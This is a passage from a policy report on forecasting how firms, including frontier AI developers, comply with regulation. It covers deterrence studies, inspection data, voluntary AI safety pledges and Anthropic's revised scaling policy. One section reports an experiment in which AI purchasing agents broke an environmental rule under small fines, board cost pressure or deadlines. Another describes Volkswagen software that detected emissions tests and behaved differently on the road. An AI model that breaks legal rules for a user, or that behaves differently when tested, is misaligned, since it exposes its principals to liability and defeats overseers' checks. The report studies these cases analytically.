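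The day-care study covered only ten centres in one city and tested a tiny fine, which limits how far its result can be generalised. A later and much larger experiment did not find the same effect. *What Motivates Effort?* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018) recruited nearly 10,000 people online to press two keys alternately for ten minutes, under 18 different arrangements for pay and encouragement. People offered a very low rate of pay made no less effort than people offered no extra pay. Both results can be right, because pressing keys for a stranger carries less moral weight than making a teacher wait. The day-care study shows that a fine can backfire, but nobody has shown that a fine on a large company has done so for the same reason.

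### Forecasting the results of experiments

The key-pressing experiment also tested whether experts could predict human conduct, which is close to what legal scholars such as Posner doubted. After learning the results of three arrangements, 208 academic experts forecast how hard people would work under the other 15.

In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), DellaVigna and Pope report that the average of the experts' forecasts was quite accurate, but most individual forecasts were not. The average was more accurate than 96% of them. Senior or much-cited academics did no better than their colleagues. The experts' numerical forecasts were more accurate than those of students and other amateurs, but the amateurs were just as good at ranking the arrangements from least to most effective. A sizeable share of the experts wrongly expected the very low pay to reduce effort, perhaps because they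 remembered results like the day-care fine.

A legislature could therefore reasonably ask 20 specialists how developers will respond to a draft clause and average their answers, but it should be wary of relying on the most eminent one. However, the experts in this test knew the task exactly and had seen three results from it, a great advantage that nobody forecasting Ashby's response to a new law has.

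Forecasters who rely on published studies may also overestimate how much an intervention will change behaviour. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) examined nudges, which are small changes such as a reworded letter. It compared trials published in academic journals with 126 trials, covering 23 million people, by two organisations that run nudges for American government agencies. The average nudge raised the share of people who did the desired thing by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and 1.4 points in the government trials.

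DellaVigna and Linos attribute roughly 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Small studies reach statistical significance only when the measured effect is large, and journals prefer significant results. The rest of the gap reflects differences such as the topic and the type of nudge. A forecaster who relied on the published average would have predicted the right direction but overestimated the effect by a factor of six. That factor comes from messages to individuals and may not apply to inspections of firms, but it is a reason to treat a single published effect as a likely overestimate.

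### AI agents under an environmental rule

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) applied theories of compliance to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks for a user. The experiment provides no direct evidence about companies, but it is relevant because researchers might be tempted to use language models as cheap substitutes for firms, and because the experimenters could vary the rule, the fine and the social pressure one at a time.

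Twelve AI models played a purchasing assistant at an imaginary company. Ten were open-weight, which means anyone can download and run them. The other two, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, were closed. An employee asked the assistant which of five suppliers should provide printer toner. The cheapest supplier with an environmental certificate charged $5,200 and the cheapest without one charged $2,800, so obeying a rule that favoured certified suppliers cost an extra $2,400.

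The researchers varied the wording of the rule, so that the assistant read that state regulation required certified suppliers, only that a regulation existed, or that a regulation existed but following it was not mandatory. They also varied what the assistant knew about enforcement. Some versions gave no information, some described an audit as "unlikely but possible" with a fine of $2,400, and some described it as "likely" with a fine of $7,200. A middle level fell between the last two. If "unlikely" means a 20% chance and "likely" means 80%, the expected fines are $480 and $5,760. A risk-neutral buyer would break the rule in the first case and obey it in the second.

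The table shows how often seven of the twelve models chose a certified supplier, as a percentage of their answers. Each percentage is based on at most 25 answers, so differences of about 10 points could easily be due to chance.

| Model | Rule required, no fine mentioned | Rule required, small fine | Rule mentioned, no fine mentioned | Rule not mandatory, large fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
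| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100 | 93 | 93 | 71 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 100 | 60 | 68 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100 | 48 | 32 | 48 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 | 40 | 18 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83 | 62 | 19 | 27 |

Qwen and GPT-OSS behaved as if the rule were binding, which Okamoto and colleagues liken to legitimacy. Gemini behaved more like a calculating firm. It complied 100% of the time when given only the requirement, 34% when also told of the small fine, and 100% when told of the large one.

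Okamoto and colleagues compare Gemini's fall to the day-care result and argue that ordinary deterrence can't explain it. The comparison is apt, but the earlier objection applies to this argument too. The sentence that introduced the fine also said that an audit was unlikely, so an agent that had assumed strict enforcement learned that the risk was low. When the rule was a requirement, five of the twelve models stayed at 100% after reading about the small fine, although the paper's introduction describes a substantial drop across all models.

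The researchers then added pressure from other people, usually with the version of the rule that merely mentioned the regulation.

| Source of pressure | What the agent read | Effect on compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Permission to use whichever supplier made most sense | 0% in 15 of 48 combinations of model and level of enforcement |
| Board | Cutting costs is the top priority | 0% to 4% in five models, whatever the fine |
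| Another office, fined | The office had just paid $4,800 for a similar order | With the small fine, Grok rose from 8% to 92% and Gemini from 12% to 80% |
| Another office, not caught | The office saved money and had no audit | Clear falls in two models, of 41 and 28 points |
| Deadline | Delivery from both certified suppliers was too slow | With the small fine, 9% or less in all twelve models |

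The board in effect told the agent to apply Becker's condition, by counting fines as a cost and not letting them override savings when the expected fine was smaller. Yet five models almost never complied, even when the expected fine was more than twice the saving. They seem to have followed the board's general wish to save money without comparing the two amounts.

Okamoto and colleagues put the most emphasis on the deadline, which they call a universal vulnerability. But the message was harsher than ordinary time pressure because it ruled out both certified suppliers by name. The percentages exclude agents that declined to recommend any supplier, which was arguably the right answer. When the researchers also told the agents to follow the law regardless of what a user asked, Qwen returned to 100% and three models stayed at zero.

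Social pressure could also improve compliance. Averaged across the models, 69% of answers complied when the agent read about the government regulation without a fine. When the agent instead read that local groups were criticising companies without certified suppliers, 94% complied, and with press coverage 92% did. This is roughly what the social licence model would predict, although these agents have no reputation to lose.

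Across the three wordings and four levels of enforcement, overall compliance ranged from 43.5% in the least compliant model to 89.5% in the most compliant. Okamoto and colleagues report that neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of their training predicted how compliant a model would be. Models trained mainly to carry out tasks appeared at both ends of the range, as did models that their developers described as aligned for safety. With twelve models, only a fairly strong correlation (about 0.58 or more) would have been statistically significant. A model's behaviour in the first set of trials did predict its behaviour in the later ones.

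The main difficulty in simulating a firm with a language model is that models differ so much from one another. Suppose a researcher asks a model to play Ashby's board and decide whether to run the $30 million test under a $1 million fine. Judging by the toner experiment, Qwen might run the test every time and Gemini only a third of the time, and the simulation would not show which of them resembled a real board. Small changes of wording could matter as much as the law. When the researchers called the medium penalty a "charge" instead of a "fine", Gemini's compliance dropped from 64% to 28%.

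Language models are also trained on a great deal of social science. A model that responds to a small fine by breaking the rule may be reproducing the published day-care result rather than simulating how a manager would decide. A simulation would deserve some trust if it first reproduced the results of experiments on real firms, including the sizes of the effects, with the model and wording fixed beforehand. The results of those experiments would have to be unpublished when the model was trained, because the training data probably include the studies of Gujarat's auditors and Norway's importers.

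## Records and surveys from other regulated industries

Regulators have kept records on factories, farms and banks for decades, and researchers have asked managers in those industries why they obey the rules. These sources cover far more firms than the experiments do, but they are harder to interpret because regulators choose which firms to inspect and managers choose what to tell researchers.

### What the pooled studies find

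*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 estimates from 58 studies of how well legal measures deter corporate crime. It compared laws, punishments such as fines, regulatory policies such as inspections, and mixtures of these. Among the single measures, only regulatory policies significantly reduced offending by companies, and not in every type of study. Mixtures reduced offending by both companies and individuals, and more consistently.

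The numbers come from an earlier, longer report by the same team, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues' *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014). Some of the studies compared two groups, such as inspected and uninspected firms, and the report gives the difference in standard deviations. Others correlated the strength of a measure with the amount of offending, on a scale from −1 to 1. The table gives the averages for companies, from studies that compared firms at one point in time. A positive number means less offending.

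| Measure | Type of estimate | Number of estimates | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | Difference between groups | 5 | 0.02 | Just below 0 to 0.04 |
| Punishments | Difference between groups | 5 | 0.20 | −1.10 to 1.50 |
| Punishments | Correlation | 10 | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Regulatory policies | Difference between groups | 8 | 0.87 | 0.44 to 1.30 |
| Regulatory policies | Correlation | 18 | −0.06 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
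| Mixtures | Correlation | 6 | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

For regulatory policies, the group comparisons found much less offending, while the correlations found slightly more, though that increase could be due to chance. Simpson and colleagues suggest that regulation may provoke defiance beyond some point, but they call this conjecture. The correlations may also arise because agencies tend to inspect the firms they suspect.

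The effect of mixtures is real but small. A correlation of 0.114 accounts for about 1.3% (0.114²) of the variation in offending between firms, so it would hardly help a regulator identify offenders. The team calculated 25 averages across companies, individuals and regions, and four were statistically significant. About one would have been significant by chance even if nothing worked. Older studies and those with weaker designs tended to find larger effects.

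Readers of the same report have drawn different conclusions from it. CrimeSolutions' *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a profile on a US Justice Department website, rates these strategies "Ineffective". For regulatory policies it cites the 18 correlations but not the eight group comparisons, and it leaves out mixtures. John Braithwaite's *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016) found the team's conclusions credible within the considerable limits of the data. Braithwaite has a stake in the findings, since the result for mixtures seems to favour responsive regulation, which he helped to invent.

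The team later criticised its own method in *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity* (Rorie, Alper and colleagues, 2018). The team's definition of corporate crime covers everything from price-fixing to failing to file a report, and they warned that pooling studies of such different offences may break an assumption of the method. If a fine cut price-fixing by 20% and had no effect on late reports, the average of 10% would be wrong about both. *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence* (Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson, 2020) gave August 2021 as the due date for an updated review, but 3ie's online map of evidence lists the update as ongoing.

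Other reviews agree that inspections have better support than fines. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2021), a chapter in *The Cambridge Handbook of Compliance*, concludes that new laws alone are ineffective and that fines seem to work only briefly, and only when they are very high. In *Stimulating Regulatory Compliance and Ethical Behavior of Organizations* (2024), Ishwardat, van Steenbergen and colleagues reviewed 35 articles and found mixed results for sanctions and better results for inspections. They did not search for the articles systematically, and the Dutch financial regulator paid for most of the project.

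The evidence is strongest for workplace safety. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that inspected workplaces have a 25% lower risk of injuries than uninspected ones (confidence interval 3% to 43%). Their risk of breaking safety rules was 32% lower, but that confidence interval just includes no effect. The 25% reduction in injuries is well above the 9.4% found in California's randomised inspections, which may be because weaker study designs exaggerate the effect. An earlier review, *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries*, found that inspections reduce injuries in the long term but not the short term, and that the effect of fines is uncertain.

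In terms of Becker's condition, these reviews support raising p, the chance of a sanction, more than raising F, its size, although advice from inspectors may explain part of the benefit. This raises doubts about the American state laws on frontier AI, which specify fines in detail but, except for the Illinois audits, provide for little routine checking.

### The Harrington paradox

In 1988, the economist Winston Harrington tried to explain a puzzle in American pollution control that economists now call the Harrington paradox. According to *Regulatory dealing* (Heyes and Rickman, 1999), the US Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursues the violations it observes, and a firm that it does pursue faces an expected penalty far below the cost of complying, yet firms comply a significant part of the time. This seems to show that firms have stronger reasons to comply than the fines in Becker's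 condition.

Coria and Zhang's *The Harrington Paradox Squared* describes Harrington's own solution, which still assumes that firms weigh the cost of complying against the expected penalty, but makes enforcement depend on each firm's past record. In an invented example, a paper mill must spend $100,000 a year to clean its waste water, and the fine for polluting is $150,000. A mill in good standing has a 10% chance of inspection each year. If caught polluting, it pays no fine but moves to a watch list, where the chance of inspection is 50% and polluters pay the fine. It leaves the watch list when an inspector finds it clean.

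Even on the watch list, the expected fine is only $75,000 a year, so Becker's condition predicts that the mill never complies. But a mill that pollutes there stays there, and keeps paying $75,000 a year on average. If it cleans up instead, it spends an average of two years on the list, at a cost of $200,000, and then pollutes freely for an average of ten years before an inspector catches it again. Its average cost is

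$200,000 / (2 + 10) ≈ $16,700 a year

The mill therefore complies whenever it is on the list. An outsider would see one inspection every six years, no fines, and compliance in two years out of twelve. If the regulator also gave mills in good standing a 50% chance of inspection, the mill would comply half the time and still pay no fines. Coria and Zhang propose basing a firm's standing partly on whether it has adopted cleaner technology, which they find would increase deterrence and encourage adoption.

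Heyes and Rickman offer another solution, in which the agency tolerates some violations to get compliance elsewhere. Suppose a firm has two leaks. One costs $40,000 to fix and the other $120,000, and the expected penalty for each is $30,000. If the agency penalises each leak separately, the firm fixes neither and expects to pay $60,000. If the agency offers to overlook the expensive leak in return for repairing the cheap one, the firm saves $20,000 by agreeing. The agency's records would then contain an ignored violation and a repair that the fine alone could not explain.

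Both solutions assume that the paradox exists. Nyborg and Telle (2006), in *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation*, checked this with Norwegian enforcement data and found that firms behaved much as Becker's condition predicts. The overall pattern was the same, with less than one inspection a year, few fines and few serious violations, but the paradox came from combining two kinds of violation. Minor violations were common, and the authorities rarely did much about them. Serious violations were less common, and the authorities could credibly threaten to punish them harshly. In the working-paper version, *A dissolving paradox*, Nyborg and Telle argue that the literature does not document the paradox well and that readers should be sceptical of it.

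The pulp mills that Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton studied are harder to fit into the deterrence model, because they released only 37% of what their permits allowed, and fines apply only above the limit. Some of the gap could still be a safety margin. If daily discharge is normally distributed with a standard deviation of a quarter of the limit, a mill that averages 75% of the limit would exceed it on about 58 days a year, and one that averages 37% would exceed it on about two. A company that cared only about fines might therefore aim well below the limit, though perhaps not as low as 37%.

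*Shades of Green* (2003), a later book by the same researchers, found that managers' attitudes and local pressure explained differences between the mills better than the regulations each one faced. With only 14 mills, the researchers could interview the people in charge of every one, as an official could with the frontier developers. But they learned about attitudes and performance at the same time, so the book explains the mills' records without testing whether interviews would have predicted them.

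### Publicity and voluntary programmes

Social pressure also had a large effect in a study of press releases. In 2009, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about inspections that led to fines above a cutoff of roughly $40,000. A workplace fined slightly more than the cutoff is probably much like one fined slightly less, so comparing the two comes close to a randomised experiment. The economist Matthew Johnson used this comparison in *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) to measure the effect on other firms nearby. After a press release, workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres had 73% fewer violations. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

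This quantifies the claim in Bowles's rule of thumb that firms behave better when they see the authorities catch a cheat. Johnson found signs that employers were mainly trying to avoid costly reactions from their own workers. That fits the social licence model and gives some support to the idea that Ashby's staff could exert the kind of pressure that a mill's neighbours do. The effect may not be the same size for frontier developers, because a worker can see an unguarded machine more easily than most of Ashby's staff could see that a test was skipped. Frontier developers would also hear of a rival's violation without a press release, since there are so few of them and newspapers follow them closely.

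An industry's promise to regulate itself seems to have much less effect. American chemical companies launched Responsible Care in 1989, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. Members of the main trade association promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution and emergency planning. In its early years, the programme had no outside audits and no real penalty for members that ignored the codes.

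King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tracked toxic emissions from chemical plants through the early years of the industry's Responsible Care programme. Members did not improve faster than other firms, and may have improved more slowly. DiMaggio and Powell's theory would predict some improvement, because the firms belonged to the same association and shared professional norms. King and Lenox concluded that opportunism could overcome such pressures when nobody punished it. Companies chose whether to join, so the comparison can't rule out that members would have done even worse without the programme. The finding is still evidence against treating membership as a sign of a cleaner plant, and one reason to check AI developers' pledges against their conduct.

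### Passing the test and defeating its purpose

Researchers could judge Responsible Care because they had data on emissions as well as promises. But evasion sometimes distorts the official data. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests for years. In September 2015, the Environmental Protection Agency announced that roughly half a million of them had software that detected laboratory tests, from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and then turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

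A forecaster who predicted every year that Volkswagen would pass its emissions tests would have been right until 2015 without knowing anything about the pollution. Any score of developers' compliance that relies on the tests they report has the same problem. Volkswagen behaved worse than Larkfield, the invented developer with the two-day test, because Volkswagen built a device to deceive the tester, while Larkfield described its test accurately. In both cases, the test result was a poor indication of the danger in ordinary use.

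Volkswagen agreed in 2017 to pay $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties for cheating on emissions tests. Suppose compliant equipment would have cost $300 more per car, or $150 million for half a million cars. Any chance of detection above 3.5% would then have made cheating unprofitable, even before counting lost customers. Someone at the company may have thought the chance was lower. It is equally possible that the engineers and managers involved never made the calculation, because they faced a deadline and the company would pay the penalty.

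Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. They only had to measure emissions under conditions that the software did not detect as a test, which they could do without understanding Volkswagen's motives. The unannounced repeat readings in Gujarat worked for a similar reason. For a frontier developer, the equivalent would be to examine how a model behaves with real users as well as in the framework's test.

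### Predicting which workplaces are dangerous

The best direct evidence that records can predict conduct at individual sites again comes from OSHA. Under one programme, the agency randomly chose which eligible workplaces to inspect. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) found in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%. That implies about 27 serious injuries per workplace over five years without an inspection.

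They then used machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in past cases, to ask which workplaces OSHA should have visited. One approach picked the workplaces with the most predicted injuries, and the other picked those where an inspection would prevent the most injuries. These may be different workplaces. For example, a warehouse might have 40 predicted injuries, nearly all from heavy lifting that no rule covers, so an inspection would prevent only one. A factory might have 20, many from unguarded machines, so an inspection would prevent five.

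OSHA could have averted up to twice as many injuries if it had inspected the workplaces where inspections were predicted to prevent the most injuries. If each of 1,000 inspections prevented 2.4 injuries, for example, doubling the effect would prevent another 2,400 without any more inspectors. Inspecting the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have done nearly as well, and it is much easier to predict how dangerous a workplace is than how it will respond to an inspection. These gains are calculated from past data, and OSHA has not yet tested them by inspecting the workplaces the model selected. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), by the same economists, urges the agency to adopt the method.

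Injury records can be unreliable because employers supply them. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* argues that choosing workplaces to inspect by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many firms that obey every rule, and misses dangerous ones that report inaccurately or whose hazards have not yet hurt anyone. The researchers it describes planned to add dozens of other facts about each workplace, including signs of financial trouble, which the deterrence model would also treat as a warning sign. But an algorithm trained on reported injuries could still learn to overlook firms that hide them.

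Statistical targeting doesn't depend on any behavioural model. It can identify a factory as likely to be dangerous without establishing whether the owner is greedy, ignorant or short of staff, as long as similar factories were dangerous in the past. Regulators can therefore use it without settling the dispute between Posner and the behavioural economists. But while it can rank workplaces by risk under the current rules, it can't forecast how they would respond to a fine ten times as large if none of them has ever faced one.

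The method works for OSHA because there are thousands of similar workplaces, serious injuries are common, and a random draw decided which workplaces were inspected. With only five frontier developers, researchers would have to fit a formula to four and test it on the fifth, which may differ from the others in almost every respect. They would also have too few outcomes to study. At 27 injuries each, 1,000 workplaces provide 27,000 injuries, whereas AI developers have not yet caused a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it. Researchers would have to use smaller failures, such as late reports, and nobody knows whether those predict large ones.

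Events inside a developer are more numerous. If Ashby's monitoring software produces 50,000 alerts a year, the company or an auditor could investigate 1,000 at random, learn what the serious ones have in common, and use the result to choose which others to review again. This would make it harder for a serious incident to go unnoticed among alerts that staff close in ten minutes, although it would not predict whether Ashby obeys the law. Staff would also keep learning from the random checks how often a seemingly routine alert is serious.

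### Asking people why they comply

Targeting can identify a dangerous workplace without explaining why it is dangerous, so researchers usually study motives by asking people. *Motivation for Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Winter and May, 2001) reports a survey of Danish farmers. Farmers who knew the rules complied more, and a sense of duty and pressure from other people mattered about as much as calculations of cost and punishment. The review by Ishwardat and colleagues points in a similar direction. In the studies it covers, knowledge, social norms and considered motives had more effect than automatic reactions such as fear of punishment.

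Surveys have also been one of the few ways to test responsive regulation. In *Testing Responsive Regulation in Regulatory Enforcement* (2009), Nielsen and Parker asked Australian businesses about their dealings with the national competition and consumer regulator. They found little sign that officials escalated when a firm resisted and relented when it cooperated, and weak evidence that firms behaved better where officials did so. Treating firms respectfully and helping them put things right had a clearer effect on managers' attitudes, but not on what their firms did. If the same held for frontier AI, and Ashby's executives left a hearing feeling well treated, the regulator would still know little about whether they would run the $30 million test.

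These answers are less reliable than they look. People prefer to say that they act from duty rather than fear, and they may believe it. A manager may also come up with a respectable reason afterwards for something her company did out of habit. Regulators send out some of the surveys, which gives firms another reason to make themselves look good. In the review by Ishwardat and colleagues, 24 studies measured only compliance. Of these, 13 used records of what firms had done, and nine relied on firms' own accounts.

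The problem is worst when the same person reports both the motive and the conduct. Suppose that 50 of 100 managers feel a duty to obey, that 50 of the 100 firms comply, and that the two have nothing to do with each other. If 40 of the managers, spread evenly across all the groups, claim both duty and compliance whatever the truth, and the other 60 answer honestly, the survey gives these results:

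| | Says the firm complies | Says it does not | Share claiming compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims a sense of duty | 55 | 15 | 79% |
| Claims no sense of duty | 15 | 15 | 50% |

A researcher would conclude that duty raises compliance by 29 percentage points, although it has no effect. Official records would correct this error by showing that half the firms in each row actually comply. But records also have gaps when firms supply them, as the self-audits in Norway showed.

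Most of the survey evidence on AI companies is about staff rather than firms. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry. The studies cover safety as well as subjects such as fairness, privacy and transparency, and are not specifically about frontier developers. Staff have become more aware of these issues, and the work has become more professional and routine, but many still lack training and support from their organisations. Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 studies with an average of 27 participants. Only two studies ran a controlled experiment.

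Deng and colleagues want regulators to prioritise substantive accountability over procedural compliance, a remedy that Edelman's account of symbolic compliance would also suggest. They also advise policymakers to use the expectation of regulation to encourage companies to build their capacity for this work. A law could have this effect by changing arguments inside the company. A safety manager at Ashby who has failed for two years to get money for better testing can tell the board that an auditor will soon ask about it. The date the audits begin might matter more to her case than the size of the fine.

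Interviews are a reasonable way to learn about such arguments, but the people who do safety work have an interest in saying that regulation strengthens their position. Budgets and hiring records would be better evidence. The records would have to start before the law took effect, because a company that hires testers in 2027 to prepare for an Illinois audit in 2028 will show no change in the year the audits begin.

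## How developers kept their voluntary safety commitments

Frontier developers were making public safety promises more than two years before California's law took effect. These pledges are useful for testing the models because breaking one carries almost no legal penalty. With F close to zero, the condition g < pF + qR shrinks to

g < qR

If Ashby keeps a promise that no law enforces, and doing so puts it at a disadvantage to its rivals, it must be protecting its reputation, following its industry's norms or acting on its managers' beliefs, rather than avoiding a fine. Its reason must outweigh that disadvantage.

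Pledges don't isolate these motives perfectly. A company chooses which pledges to sign, so it may promise only what it already does. It may also keep a pledge to convince legislators that they don't need to pass a law, in which case it is still responding to the possibility of a future fine.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House, including to test models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights and report models' limitations. Eight more companies signed in September. Apple became the 16th company to sign in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

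Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording. Two researchers separately scored every company, giving a point only for evidence in documents the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Two people assigning the same number of points at random would have agreed about half the time, so many of the promises were evidently hard to interpret.

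Companies scored 53.3% on average, with OpenAI highest at 83.3% and Apple lowest at 13.3%. Small differences mean little, since a single indicator accounts for OpenAI's lead over Anthropic, which scored 80%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for those that signed in September. Both groups had at least 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect the gap arose because the commitments suited the first group's business better.

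Signing early did not guarantee a high score, as Inflection signed in July 2023 and scored 36.7%. The other six July signatories averaged 74.4%. All six belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes advice on frontier safety. DiMaggio and Powell would expect members of such a body to adopt similar practices, but wealth could also explain the higher scores, because these members are among the richest developers and can afford more staff to write documents. King and Lenox found no such advantage for members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, but they measured emissions, whereas Wang and colleagues measured what companies published.

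The scores varied widely from one promise to another.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Report uses for which the model is unsuitable | 15 |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Test for every kind of risk named in the commitments | 2 |
| Share safety information with governments | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
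| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Reporting what a model can do helps to sell it, and Wang and colleagues attribute that perfect score to market forces. Protecting model weights had the lowest average of any whole commitment, at 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but only 17% fits its scores for individual companies.) The scores probably understate what companies do to protect their weights. A thief who stole Ashby's weights would get its main product for nothing, so Ashby has a commercial reason to guard them, but for security it may not publish how it does so. Some signatories also train few models of their own and had little to protect.

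The highest average score, 92.2%, was for marking AI-generated images and audio. This figure is inflated because companies that make no image or audio models could get full marks. The eight companies that do make them averaged 83.9%.

Wang and colleagues had no scores from before July 2023, so they could not tell whether the White House pledge changed what any company did. A company that had always published its models' abilities got the same point as one that started because of the pledge.

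### The Seoul frameworks

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025, and four more joined later. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes their strongest promise, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below a threshold.

Four companies had published frameworks by September 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic, a small developer of coding models. By May 2025, *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) counted 12. The most recent count, in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), was still 12 in December 2025. The eight companies that joined the first four were Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft,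 Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. By December 2025, the other eight signatories, including all three Chinese ones (MiniMax, Zhipu.ai and 01.ai), were ten months late.

The deadline therefore seems to have influenced companies that would have published anyway or were close to doing so, and the total did not rise in the seven months after May 2025. A forecaster who assumed that companies would keep a voluntary public promise would have been wrong about 40% of the signatories, but right about OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, the developers that journalists and legislators watch most closely.

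METR also checked which elements each framework contains.

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Some form of oversight | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing meant to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

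Elements that could stop a product are less common than those that describe safeguards. Six frameworks include both halting conditions, and Cohere's includes neither. Larkfield's two-day test also lacked the element that is most often missing. Some wording commits a company to very little, such as the description in xAI's framework of thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize".

The resemblance between the frameworks supports DiMaggio and Powell somewhat, but less than it seems to. The Seoul text committed every signatory to setting thresholds, and METR had proposed such frameworks in 2023, so companies may have been following the same instructions rather than copying each other.

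### Independent ratings

Counting a framework's elements does not measure their quality. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues rated the same number of frameworks for SaferAI, a non-profit. They used 65 weighted criteria, which drew on older industries such as aviation and nuclear power and covered how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. The scores were low, though they say this may be natural in such a young field. They also found the commitments too vague for anyone to predict what a company would decide or check later whether it had kept its word.

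Vague commitments are a serious problem for anyone testing behavioural models. If a developer promises "appropriate" testing, no outcome can count as a breach, and a forecast that the developer will comply can't fail. SaferAI's rating also covers only documents, so a careful developer with a short framework would score badly, while a careless one with a well-drafted framework might score well. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* notes that outsiders often can't tell whether companies follow their frameworks. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission outside reviews of their compliance.

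By at least one measure, developers have recently become less open. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores them on what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69. Changes in which companies are scored or what they are asked can move the average. Companies that prepared their own reports for the index also scored considerably higher, so a low score may partly reflect a company's unwillingness to prepare one.

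Five members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) ranked in the middle of the 2025 index, behind companies that sell mainly to businesses. The index's researchers suggest that the five want to avoid a low score but gain little from a high one. If so, R in the deterrence condition is large for a developer that falls conspicuously behind its peers and close to zero for one that merely fails to lead. Reputation would then raise developers only to their group's average, and DiMaggio and Powell predict a similar result from copying.

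### Anthropic withdraws a promise

The promises described so far would have required little sacrifice to keep, but Anthropic had made a more demanding one. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, tied each level of capability to required safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

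On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped that commitment. The company told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense while others raced ahead, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026). Anthropic also argued in the new policy that if one careful developer stopped while careless ones continued, this "could result in a world that is less safe" (quoted in Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted*, 2026).

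Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the old promise with a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review of those reports. An appendix lists commitments relating to competitors.

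Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now treat every developer's safety promises as worthless. Many of them expected Anthropic to make some effort in future, but nothing that would much interfere with its business plans. He also asked why any other developer should make the commitment if Anthropic couldn't.

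Anthropic's safety argument for withdrawing its promise to stop unilaterally could be true, but a company that cared only about revenue would have the same reason to make it. The argument is at least coherent under the race models. When the risk of disaster is 70%, a developer in those models does best to match its rival, so it could withdraw a promise to stop unilaterally and still want everyone to stop. The new policy opens with recommendations for the whole industry, which fits that reading. A better test would be whether Anthropic restores the promise if a law or treaty binds its rivals too.

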